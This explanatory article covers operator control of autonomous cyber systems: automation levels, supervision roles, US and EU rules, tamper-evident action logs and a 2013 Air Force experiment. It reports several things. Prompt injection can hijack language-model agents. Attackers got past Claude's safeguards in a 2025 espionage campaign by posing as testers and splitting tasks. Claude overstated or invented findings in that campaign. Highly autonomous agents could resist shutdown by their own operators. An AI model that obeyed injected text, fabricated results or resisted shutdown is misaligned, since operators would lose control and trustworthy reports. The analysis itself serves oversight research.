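# Operator Interfaces for Autonomous Cyber Systems

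## What an operator of an autonomous cyber system directs, monitors and stops

An autonomous cyber system is software that selects and carries out actions on a computer network with little or no human input at each step. Many defend a network by looking for signs of an intrusion, cutting off infected machines, changing firewall rules or installing patches. Others look for flaws or break in, either to test the defences for the network's owner or to attack a real victim. The operator is the person who directs the system, watches it and can stop it while it runs. The operator interface is everything that connects the operator to the system, including the alert screen, the permissions file and the stop button.

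Suppose an autonomous cyber system guards a company's network, and at 2:10 a.m. the payroll server starts logging in to forty other machines with an administrator's password. The system classifies the pattern as an intruder spreading from machine to machine and selects a response that isolates the server by blocking all its traffic except one channel for the security team. Isolation traps the intruder on one machine if the classification is correct, but halts the payroll run for no reason if a colleague has just moved a backup job to that hour. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, warn that a wrong defensive action can disrupt friendly systems and open gaps for an attacker.

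The next step depends on the role the designers gave the human. With a human in the loop, the system shows its proposal on the operator's screen and leaves the server connected until somebody approves. With a human on the loop, the system isolates the server unless a supervisor stops it, or isolates it immediately and lets the supervisor reverse the action. With a human out of the loop, the system runs unsupervised within limits that somebody set beforehand.

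The two designs produce different results when the operator does nothing. If an analyst is busy with two hundred other alerts, the in-the-loop system leaves the intruder free, while the on-the-loop system takes payroll offline. Neither default is safe in general, and the better one depends on which mistake does more harm and whether anybody can undo it. Reconnecting a server may take a minute, but no command can bring back data that has left the network. Security teams can therefore choose a different design for each kind of action.

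### Directing, monitoring and intervening

The operator directs the system mostly before any alarm. The operator gives it a goal, such as keeping intruders off the finance machines, and a scope, which defines which systems it may act on and what kinds of action it may take. The operator also sets limits within that scope, such as isolating at most five machines an hour or never touching the server that handles logins.

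An operator can limit what an autonomous system is able to do separately from deciding how closely to supervise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's agency, its capacity to carry out intended actions, from its autonomy, the extent to which its developers designed it to run without user involvement. Its example of low agency with high autonomy is a program that can call only a calculator but runs all day unattended. Similarly, a defensive system that holds no credentials for a network's firewall cannot misuse the firewall, even when no operator is watching.

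The operator monitors the system's state, intent and uncertainty. State includes which machines are isolated, which commands are still running and which sensors have stopped reporting. Intent is what the system will do next and why, and an operator who cannot see it cannot veto an action before it happens. Uncertainty is the easiest of the three for designers to leave out. An analyst who sees "intruder spreading, 94%" can judge the alert better if the screen also shows that the software had no access to the backup schedule.

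Operators intervene through several controls that are easy to confuse. Approval releases one waiting action, and a veto cancels one before it takes effect. A pause suspends the system with its task intact, while a stop ends the run. Rollback reverses an action and restores the earlier state. Stopping the system does not undo its actions, so if it has mistakenly isolated a payroll server, the server stays offline after the stop. Interrupting an unfinished action is worse, because a partly installed patch may leave a machine in a state that nobody planned for. To reconstruct events afterwards, staff need an action record, which stores the evidence, the decision, the authority behind it, the time and the outcome.

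### Levels of automation

Engineers faced the same division of labour with undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control these vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how that changes with the degree of automation. It included a ten-level scale that later writers usually reprint in condensed form. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, brought a condensed version into general use in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. For the payroll server, the levels are as follows.

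| Level | What the computer does | The payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The analyst notices the logins and disconnects the server by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every available response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists isolation, a password reset and further watching |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends isolation, and the analyst carries it out |
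| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The system isolates the server after a click |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The system isolates the server after sixty seconds unless the analyst objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The system isolates the server and sends an alert |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The analyst learns of the isolation by querying the system |
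| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | An alert goes out if the software rates the event as serious |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The server drops off the network with no message |

Level 5 is the plainest form of human in the loop, and level 6 is human on the loop. Level 7 also counts as on the loop if a supervisor is watching and has a working rollback. From level 7 up, the computer always acts, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out. The scale therefore mostly measures authority at its lower levels and information at its upper levels, which is one reason a single number describes a product badly.

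Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by splitting the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The system on the payroll network automatically gathers and scores logs from thousands of machines, waits for a human decision, and then carries out the isolation in a second without further help. It is highly automated in gathering, analysing and acting, but only moderately automated in deciding. A vendor can therefore accurately describe it as "human-controlled", and a critic can accurately describe it as "almost fully automatic".

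The split also shows a weakness in approval. When software gathers and analyzes the evidence, the person who decides relies on the software's account of it. Two products may both wait for the operator's approval, but one shows the raw login records and the other shows only a score. The operator has the same formal power in both, but needs the records to find out that the score is wrong. In the model, the main test of a proposed level of automation is how it affects people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes are secondary tests.

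### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues wrote about a newer kind of software, the language-model agent, in which a large language model plans and uses software tools over many steps. They ranked degrees of autonomy by the role left to the user, and illustrated every role with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

As an *operator*, the user does the planning, and the agent acts only when the user requests or approves it. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning, edits the agent's plan directly and can take over its work at any time. As a *consultant*, the user comments while the agent leads, and can pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but may be unable to take over. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone, such as when it lacks a password or needs approval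 for a consequential action. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval. As an *observer*, the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch that ends all activity.

"Operator" here means the most hands-on role, but in most writing on control rooms and networks it means whoever is in charge of the machine, at any level. "Consultant" is more confusing. *Levels of Autonomy* uses it for the person when the agent leads, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, also lists a scale in which the AI is the consultant and takes a substantive role only when a human invokes it.

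The five roles also do not match the three control relationships exactly. An approver is in the loop only for the actions on the approval list, and most of an approver-level agent's actions are not on it. The supervisor with a sixty-second veto has no exact counterpart among the five roles. An observer's off-switch is much less precise than a veto, because it cannot cancel one wrong isolation while letting the nine correct ones proceed.

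The framework's central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. For interface design this seems largely right, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. The claim is less convincing at the approver level, which works only if the agent can tell which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list that as an open question. They also propose measuring autonomy by running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes a chosen success threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. They report no trial of the method and no user study of the roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, nevertheless adopts the five levels, traces their origins to Sheridan and Verplank, and asks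 for stricter governance controls as autonomy rises.

### How attentive people lose their grip

All these scales describe what a person may do, not whether the person understands the situation well enough to do it. Human factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the night analyst, that means noticing forty logins, recognising that a stolen password is behind them, and expecting the intruder to try the login server next. An analyst who has only noticed the logins cannot yet judge the proposal.

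Automation tends to weaken this grasp. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the growth of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". When the automation fails, people in such jobs are slow to notice the failure, understand it and take over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Research on flight crews traces it partly to lost skills and partly to lost situation awareness. Vigilance drops, people passively receive information they used to seek out, and they lose the feedback that manual work provided. Despite its name, the problem can also affect an operator who is formally on the loop, with a veto button in reach, but has not needed to think about the network for three hours.

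One proposed remedy is an intermediate level of automation, which is meant to protect operators' awareness by keeping them involved in the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored various divisions of work between human and computer in a dynamic control task. The drawback on a network is that every task left to a person to keep them alert runs at human speed.

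Automation bias is a different failure, the tendency to accept a machine's action or advice without checking it. It can occur even when all the evidence is on the screen. An analyst who has approved sixty isolations this month, all of them correct, has little reason to open the login records before approving the next one. Feng and colleagues call the result rubber stamping. They also warn that an AI agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually lead a disengaged approver to accept risky actions. A 2013 Air Force experiment tried to measure the bias under four automation settings.

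Human approval shows that someone with the authority to approve a recommendation did so, but it does not guarantee that they checked it. Operators are less likely to check a recommendation when they have little time, when they have many requests to handle, or when finding out what it is based on takes a lot of work.

### Why a network is harder to show than an aircraft

Much of this research comes from aviation and process control, where displays show things that exist in physical space. A picture of an aircraft's position, heading and height resembles what the pilot sees through the window, but a network has no such natural picture. Two servers in the same rack may have no permitted connection, while a laptop on another continent can reach both with one login. *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) summarises American military doctrine as dividing cyberspace into a physical layer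 of devices, a logical layer of network abstractions and a layer of user and system accounts. A payroll server appears in all three, and a map of its place in the rack does not show whose password has leaked.

Salmond and colleagues, who work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, attribute the difficulty to three properties of cyberspace. Variety is the amount of information needed for a full description, which on a network soon exceeds what anyone can comprehend. Malleability is how easily cyberspace changes, so that altering a few bits can disable a system or redirect a large share of internet traffic. Velocity is the speed at which information moves and machines process it. They argue that together these properties make cyberspace largely inscrutable and limit what a commander can do in it. The paper leaves solutions to later work, so it gives no evidence that any particular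 display would help.

If an attacker's software performs two operations a second, it can complete 120 during a sixty-second veto window, before the defence acts. A shorter window allows fewer operations but leaves the supervisor less time to read.

An intruder on a network may control the machines that report to the defender, and can delete or forge logs. An altimeter may also fail, but in ordinary flight nobody is trying to falsify its readings. Salmond and colleagues note that whoever loses control of cyberspace can no longer be sure of the information that flows through it, and every decision based on that information is open to manipulation. Even without deception, Dotterrer and colleagues write, defenders work with partial, noisy and often delayed visibility, whereas the simulators that train defensive agents often assume complete knowledge of the network.

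Language-model agents give the intruder another way to attack. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them, so an attacker can plant a command in a document or log file that the agent will read. This technique is known as prompt injection. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which researchers defeated twelve published defences against such manipulation, with success rates above 90%. After a successful injection, the operator's display may accurately show the system's activity while the system is following the attacker's instructions.

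### The 2025 espionage campaign and the control deficit

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers got past the model's training against harmful work by posing as employees of security firms testing defences and by splitting the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate.

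The attackers were also operators, and their role resembled that of an approver. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations a second. People chose the targets and decided whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and which data to take. In one sequence, the agent spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit, while people spent two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked inside a database for two to six hours, and people then spent five to twenty minutes on review.

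The reviewers had a good deal to check in those minutes, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Claude also wrote the running documentation that let one human operator hand over to another, so the reviewers depended on written accounts from a source known to fabricate. Anthropic does not report how many recommendations the attackers turned down, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the review was real. Anthropic also inferred the percentages from request volumes and activity patterns, and it could see only the use of its own model.

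Anthropic could also stop the system by closing the accounts. It closed them as it identified them, during the ten days it spent mapping the operation. That was slow compared with the system's pace of several operations a second.

Dotterrer and colleagues see the campaign as evidence of a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agentic AI systems can do and the operational, technical, human and governance mechanisms for using them responsibly. They describe the deficit as a loop. Technical weaknesses make operators distrust the systems, which delays deployment and leaves rule-makers without the experience they need to write sensible rules. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the same technology without waiting, which pressures defenders to deploy systems whose weaknesses remain.

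The loop is plausible, but it rests on three months of weekly discussions among researchers at one military institute, along with their reading and the views of anonymous experts. The paper doesn't measure how wide the gap is. The campaign only partly fits the argument, because the attackers kept control of the main decisions. The people without control were the victims and, for a time, the company that supplied the model. The paper is more convincing on a narrower problem, how often a person should check the system's work. Verifying every action removes the speed advantage of automation, but checking too rarely lets errors build up unseen. The researchers still consider the right interval an open design problem.

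In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the United States promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators were in charge and states could pause, redirect or abort the operations. It warns that highly autonomous agents, built to survive an enemy's attempts to remove them, would be the most likely to have the means to resist being switched off by their own operators.

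## Rules on control and traceability, and the records an interface must keep

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has governed how operators control autonomous weapons since 2012, but it excludes cyber systems. Its requirements for the operator interface are still a useful starting point for network software, because none of them depends on the machine being a missile or a drone.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of an interface

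The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires an interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to "provide traceable feedback on system status", and to give trained operators clear procedures for switching system functions on and off. The second edition (2023) keeps these requirements but replaces "traceable feedback" with "transparent feedback". It also adds an example of an understandable interface, one that clearly indicates which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform.

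A night analyst who sees "Isolate payroll server?" on the screen cannot tell what will happen if nobody answers. "Isolating payroll server at 02:11:40 unless cancelled" makes clear that the system will go ahead.

The change from "traceable" to "transparent" matters more for records. Transparent feedback is visible to the operator as it appears, whereas "traceable" suggests that an investigator can follow it back later. A status light that leaves no log would arguably meet the 2023 wording but fail the 2012 wording. The 2023 edition partly makes up for this by adding a requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain technologies and data sources. Neither edition specifies what a log must contain or how long to keep it.

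Both editions require a weapon to finish an engagement within a time that fits the intentions of its commander and operator, and otherwise to break off or get further input from the operator. The 2023 edition adds geographic area and other operational limits. On a network, the scope is the equivalent of a geographic area. A defensive system built to this standard would stop and get the operator's input before following an intruder onto a supplier's machines.

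Under the definition of a supervised weapon, the operator must also be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A clear stop procedure does not meet this requirement if the command takes effect too late. Designers of a network defence would have to estimate how much harm the system could do before a supervisor's command reaches it, and slow the system or narrow its scope if that harm would be unacceptable.

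The 2012 edition of DoD Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and attacking new targets on their own if they lost communications. The policy section of the 2023 edition omits this safeguard. Autonomous cyber systems need a similar rule because an intruder may deliberately cut the supervisor's connection. If the system treats a lost connection as the absence of a veto, the intruder can disable supervision by cutting it.

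Neither edition requires a human in the loop. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon may select and attack targets by itself if senior officials approve it before development and again before fielding. At the second review, they verify that the interface meets the requirements above. The department exempts some supervised weapons from these reviews, including those that defend a base against time-critical or saturation attacks. The argument for automatic isolation on a network is similar.

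### The cyberspace exclusion and the 2026 update

None of this binds an autonomous cyber system. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the version amended in May 2017 keeps that exclusion. The 2023 edition excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", an exclusion that DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) singled out as notable. It also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only defends a network would probably fall outside the directive even without the cyberspace clause. The law of war still applies to military cyber operations, but it has no requirements for screens or logs.

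The directive is under revision. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security. It requires the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that the update is meant to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. The 2023 wording applies until a new edition takes effect. That edition could change any of the clauses above, including the cyberspace exclusion.

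### The "traceable" and "governable" principles

The defence department's ethical principles for AI do apply to cyber systems, though with less force. The Secretary of Defense adopted the five principles by memorandum in February 2020, and they cover the department's AI capabilities in general. The "traceable" principle, as the department reprints it, requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, and requires the methods, data sources and documentation to be open to audit. The "governable" principle requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

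"Traceable" in this sense mostly concerns how a system was built and how it works. A developer could document every training dataset and design decision, and an investigator might still be unable to find out why the software isolated the payroll server at 2:11 one morning. Answering that question requires a record of the individual action. "Governable" leaves a similar gap, because deactivating the software does not reconnect the server.

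The principles still formally apply. The 2023 directive requires them for AI in autonomous weapons, while their basis for AI in cyber systems is the 2020 memorandum. In 2021 the department issued a further memo with six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of the tenets at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She says the department has signalled that the tenets should be followed, but that they are "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

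Her office surveyed ten officials about ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four replied that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. We can learn little about the other projects from ten answers, and the sample covered tools for jobs such as targeting, surveillance and tactical decisions. Still, it is a poor sign that some officials don't know whether anyone will monitor the system they are building. As of February, the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

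The June memorandum also covers control, including who else might have it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises the aim as fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Mondaq reports that agencies must also use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could cut off the attackers by closing their accounts. A supplier under such a contract could not cut off an agency's system in this way, so the agency's own stop control would have to work without outside backup.

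Military doctrine is moving from approval towards supervision. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the passage comes from a chapter on the future. But "monitoring" is a vague term for an interface designer to work from, because a person monitoring a system is on the loop only if they can also stop or reverse its actions.

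The most concrete of the department's new rules are in an instruction on software development, "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. The instruction would seem to cover an autonomous system that writes patches for the department's own software, so a person would have to approve its patches to those functions.

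### The EU AI Act: logs, oversight and a narrow reach

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more detailed rules on logs and oversight, but they apply only to systems that the law classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

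Providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an intruder stays hidden for longer than that, the logs showing how they got in may already have been deleted.

Article 14 covers human oversight and names the interface as one of the means. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement goes further than the American directive's procedures for deactivation because it rules out a stop command that leaves a machine partly patched.

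Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. This duty is rather weak, because a provider might try to meet it with a printed warning. The article requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, but for most systems it does not specify whether overseers must approve actions or only be able to veto them.

Few autonomous cyber systems will have to comply. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. If an army also uses a system for civilian work, the exemption does not cover that work. The most relevant civilian high-risk category is safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. But according to recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, components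 intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. Recitals guide interpretation and have less force than articles, but a provider would have good grounds for relying on this one.

The word "solely" in the recital matters because a program at a waterworks that both blocks intruders and shuts down pumps when the pressure becomes dangerous also has a safety function. The high-risk list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour, so a security tool that scores staff as possible insider threats could arguably qualify too. The software guarding the payroll server neither performs a safety function nor evaluates staff, so both articles would normally not apply to it.

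Articles 12 and 14 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

| Rule | US military cyber system | Company's network defence | Status in October 2026 |
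|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Excluded | Not covered | 2023 wording, with an update ordered in June |
| Defence AI principles | Covered if it uses AI | Not covered | Memorandum of 2020 |
| NSPM-11 | Covered if it uses AI | Not covered | Signed in June 2026 |
| "Accelerated Mission Software" | Covers the use of AI to write or test its software | Not covered | In effect since 8 September |
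| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Excluded if its use is exclusively military | Normally not covered if its purpose is solely cybersecurity | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### An action record for the payroll server

None of these texts specifies what a cyber system must record when it isolates a server, so the designer has to decide. A reasonable test is whether someone who did not see the event could reconstruct it from the record alone. In the example below, the system responds to a false alarm, and a human on the loop has sixty seconds to veto its action.

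| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Isolate the payroll server; leave the security team's channel open |
| Evidence | Administrator logins to 40 machines, 02:10:02 to 02:10:36, with a reference to the stored login records |
| Missing evidence | No access to the backup schedule |
| Assessment | Intruder spreading, 94%; alternatives were a password reset and further watching |
| Software | Detection model 4.2; response rules, version 31 |
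| Authority | Rule 17, signed by the head of security: isolate single servers, subject to veto |
| Limits checked | First isolation this hour, maximum five; target is not the login server |
| Human part | Veto offered to the night analyst at 02:10:40; lapsed at 02:11:40 without a reply |
| Command | Sent to the firewall at 02:11:40 |
| Outcome | Firewall confirmed the block at 02:11:42; payroll run halted |
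| Rollback | Ordered by the analyst at 02:34:10; server back online at 02:35:05 |
| Later finding | False alarm: a colleague had moved a backup job |

The record should include the missing evidence, even though it does not describe anything the system did. In this case it explains the mistake and suggests a repair, which is to give the software access to the backup schedule. The record should take the outcome from the firewall, not from the system's own report that its command worked. If the software writes an explanation of its choice, the record should store that text separately from the evidence, since the explanation may be wrong.

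The system also has to write the record in stages. If it waits until the action is over, a crash partway through can leave the server offline with no entry to explain why. It should log the proposal first, then the command just before sending it, and the outcome once the firewall replies. It should add the rollback and the later finding as new entries that refer to the first, so nobody has to edit an old one.

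With a human in the loop, the record needs the approver's name and decision, and a copy of what was on the screen. It should also show how long the proposal was open and which supporting records the approver looked at. Suppose the entry reads "approved at 02:10:49 after nine seconds; summary viewed, login records not opened", and the saved screen shows the 94% score but has the note about the backup schedule on a second page. Much of the fault then lies with the layout. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because an open window does not prove that anybody read it. If managers start to penalise quick approvals, analysts will learn to leave the window open for a minute and then click. The log should also keep refusals and expired requests, because without them nobody can work out how often the approvers disagreed with the system.

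A veto needs more timestamps than an approval. The system may have sent the notice at 02:10:40, but the analyst's screen may have been locked, or the notice may have sat below two hundred other alerts. The record should therefore show both when the system sent the notice and when it appeared on a screen in use. It should list a lapsed veto as a lapse and never as consent, so that a manager who later reviews the isolation can see that nobody approved it.

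With a human out of the loop, nobody makes a decision at the time of the action that could be recorded, so the entry must be traceable to the person who set the limits. For the payroll server, it might read "standing authority 17, signed 1 September, valid until 30 November, nights only, maximum five isolations an hour, count now one". The system should save a copy of the limits with the entry, because the settings page may have changed by the time someone checks it. It should also record when a person first learned of the action. In the test incidents of 2026, some operators learned late what their agents had done.

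### Hash-chained logs

These fields are of little use if an intruder can rewrite them, and one who controls the right machine can. An insider may also want to change "lapsed without a reply" to "approved by the analyst" after a serious mistake. A hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A hash function H turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same output. In a chained log, the system computes a hash for each record from the previous hash and the new record:

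h(i) = H(h(i−1) followed by record i)

The first record uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. Every later hash then depends on all the records before it.

Suppose somebody edits record 502, the lapsed veto. When a checker recomputes H from h(501) and the altered record, the result no longer matches the stored h(502). If the forger also replaces h(502), the mismatch moves to record 503, because the system computed h(503) from the original h(502). Deleting a record from the middle, inserting one or swapping two also causes a mismatch.

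The formula contains no secret, so a forger who can write to the whole log can alter record 502 and recompute every hash after it, and the new chain will look consistent. The system therefore has to send its latest hash at regular intervals to a place the forger cannot reach, such as a machine under different administrators or another organisation. If an outside party holds the original h(600), a rewritten log will produce a different value. The mismatch proves that something up to record 600 has changed, but does not show which record. An older saved hash that still matches narrows the search to the records after it.

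The outside copies of the hashes also reveal a shortened log. If somebody deletes the last twenty records, the remaining chain is still valid, and only a saved hash from beyond the new end reveals the deletion. More recent history is at risk when the system sends hashes out less often. If it sends one every five minutes, an intruder who takes over the logging machine can rewrite, undetected, at most about the last five minutes of records and any made after the takeover.

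Long-term storage is a smaller problem. Raw login records are bulky and contain personal data, so an organisation may want to delete them after some months. If the log holds only a hash of those records, the organisation can delete the originals and still verify the hash chain, but nobody can then inspect the evidence.

A chain can't show that a record was true when the system wrote it. If the intruder fed the software forged logins, the log preserves them. It also can't prove that the analyst named in an approval was the person at the keyboard, and a digital signature helps only if nobody has stolen the analyst's key. Nor can a chain reveal an action that the system never logged, because the numbering still has no gap. To find such an action, an investigator has to compare the chain with records from other machines, such as the firewall's own list of rule changes.

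## The 2013 Air Force experiment with four automation settings

The rules on operator control don't specify how many alerts the software should handle by itself and how many it should pass to a person. James Emge, an Air Force captain, tested four automation settings for *Cognitive Augmentation for Network Defense* (2013), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Emge wanted a setting that preserved the administrator's situation awareness without letting attacks through. Nineteen volunteer administrators defended a small network against staged attacks in 20-minute runs, one at each setting.

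*Mobile Network Defense Interface for Cyber Defense and Situational Awareness* (Hannan, 2013), a thesis from the same institute and month, evidently describes the same experiment. James Hannan built one of the two interfaces, and he reports how well the administrators handled the alerts that the software left to them.

### The network and the two screens

The network consisted of virtual machines: a few workstations, a firewall, servers for web, files and mail, and a machine that generated the attacks. Each run had four waves of attacks, two to five minutes apart. A wave contained 7 to 25 attacks, each starting within ten seconds of the one before. Some flooded a server with traffic or a mailbox with messages, and others guessed passwords or sent malformed database queries. Snort, an open-source program that detects intrusions, issued alerts for the attacks, sometimes several for one attack.

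Administrators received one of the two interfaces at random. Eight worked at a desktop computer with several tools. One window listed the machines, their addresses and whether they were running, and another listed Snort's alerts, each with an identification number. Administrators responded to an alert by entering its number and a script in a third window. A fourth window listed the alerts that the administrator or the software had resolved. The desktop listed every alert, including those the software was about to handle, and made no recommendations.

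The other eleven used an iPad app with a map of the network. Particles moved along the links between machines, slowing and turning from green to red as traffic grew. Tapping a machine brought up its processor load, memory use and lost packets. When an alert needed the administrator's input, a window opened with the type of attack, its source, its target and a rating of its impact. The window also listed possible responses and highlighted the recommended one. The administrator could pick up to three and submit them without typing. A history panel showed new alerts in red, the software's actions in white, the administrator's actions in green and resolved events in blue.

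An expert system supplied the recommendations and carried out the automatic responses on both interfaces. It was a lookup table that matched each known type of alert to the actions that would resolve it.

### A scale that runs backwards

A separate program rated each alert's impact from 1 to 7, based on the type of attack and which machines were vulnerable to it. A rating of 1 meant the network was not vulnerable, and a 7 meant the target was vulnerable and could lose a lot of data or service. The automation setting was a threshold on this rating. The expert system resolved every alert rated at or above the threshold and left the rest to the administrator.

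Low numbers therefore mean more automation, the reverse of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Setting 1 is fully automated because every alert reaches the threshold, and setting 8 is fully manual because no alert can be rated 8. Emge mistakenly writes that "Level 8 is fully automated with no automated actions", but his results show that it was manual.

The two scales also measure different things. Sheridan and Verplank ranked ways for a person and a computer to share one decision, while Emge varied how many alerts each of them received. At setting 5, the software handled serious attacks at once, and the administrator was on the loop, free to reverse or add to what it did. For minor attacks, the iPad user was in the loop, with a proposal waiting for approval, while the desktop user received no proposal and did the work by hand.

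A threshold of this kind is based on the harm an attack could do, but not the harm of the response. The system would isolate a payroll server under serious attack even if payroll was running. Hannan notes that a few of the available responses could have had catastrophic effects on the network's usability. His example of a disproportionate response is shutting down the mail server to stop a flood of messages to one mailbox, which would still count as resolving the alert.

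### Alerts resolved at each setting

| Setting | Alerts the software was set to handle | Resolved, iPad | Resolved, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 99.3% (one failed run removed) | 94.4% |
| 5 | About 75% | 96.4% | 73.8% |
| 6 | Less than 1% | 68.5% | 22.2% |
| 8 | None | 67.0% | 19.8% |

The percentages cover all alerts, whether the software or the administrator resolved them. Settings 6 and 8 were almost the same test because only one type of attack had an impact of 7 and none had a 6. Snort never detected that type of attack during the iPad runs, so the iPad users worked under identical conditions at both settings, and the gap between 68.5% and 67.0% is only variation between runs.

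Emge compared the settings with a rank-sum test, which ranks the results from two settings together and calculates how often chance alone would separate them at least as much. Between settings 1 and 5, the iPad results gave no evidence of a difference (p = 0.38), while the desktop results differed significantly at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.03). He concluded that the best level of automation depends on the interface. He judged setting 5 best on the iPad because it resolved about as many alerts as full automation and kept the administrator involved. On the desktop, he considered 74% too low to defend a network and suggested setting 4, which would have left people about 15% of the alerts instead of 25%.

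The gap between iPad and desktop users is much wider when Hannan counts only the alerts left to the administrators. At setting 5, which left them a quarter of the alerts, iPad users resolved a median of 94.7% of their share and desktop users resolved 16%. At setting 8, where people had to handle every alert, the medians were 67.9% and 18.5%. Desktop users did not resolve a larger proportion of their alerts when they had fewer to handle.

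One likely reason is that they could not tell which alerts were theirs to handle. They knew the setting and could see each alert's impact rating, but several told Hannan that they had trouble telling which alerts the software had handled or would handle. With no automation, they could work through the list without worrying about repeating the software's work. The iPad avoided the problem by opening a window only for alerts that needed a person. A desktop column marking each alert "yours" or "automatic" might have removed much of the confusion.

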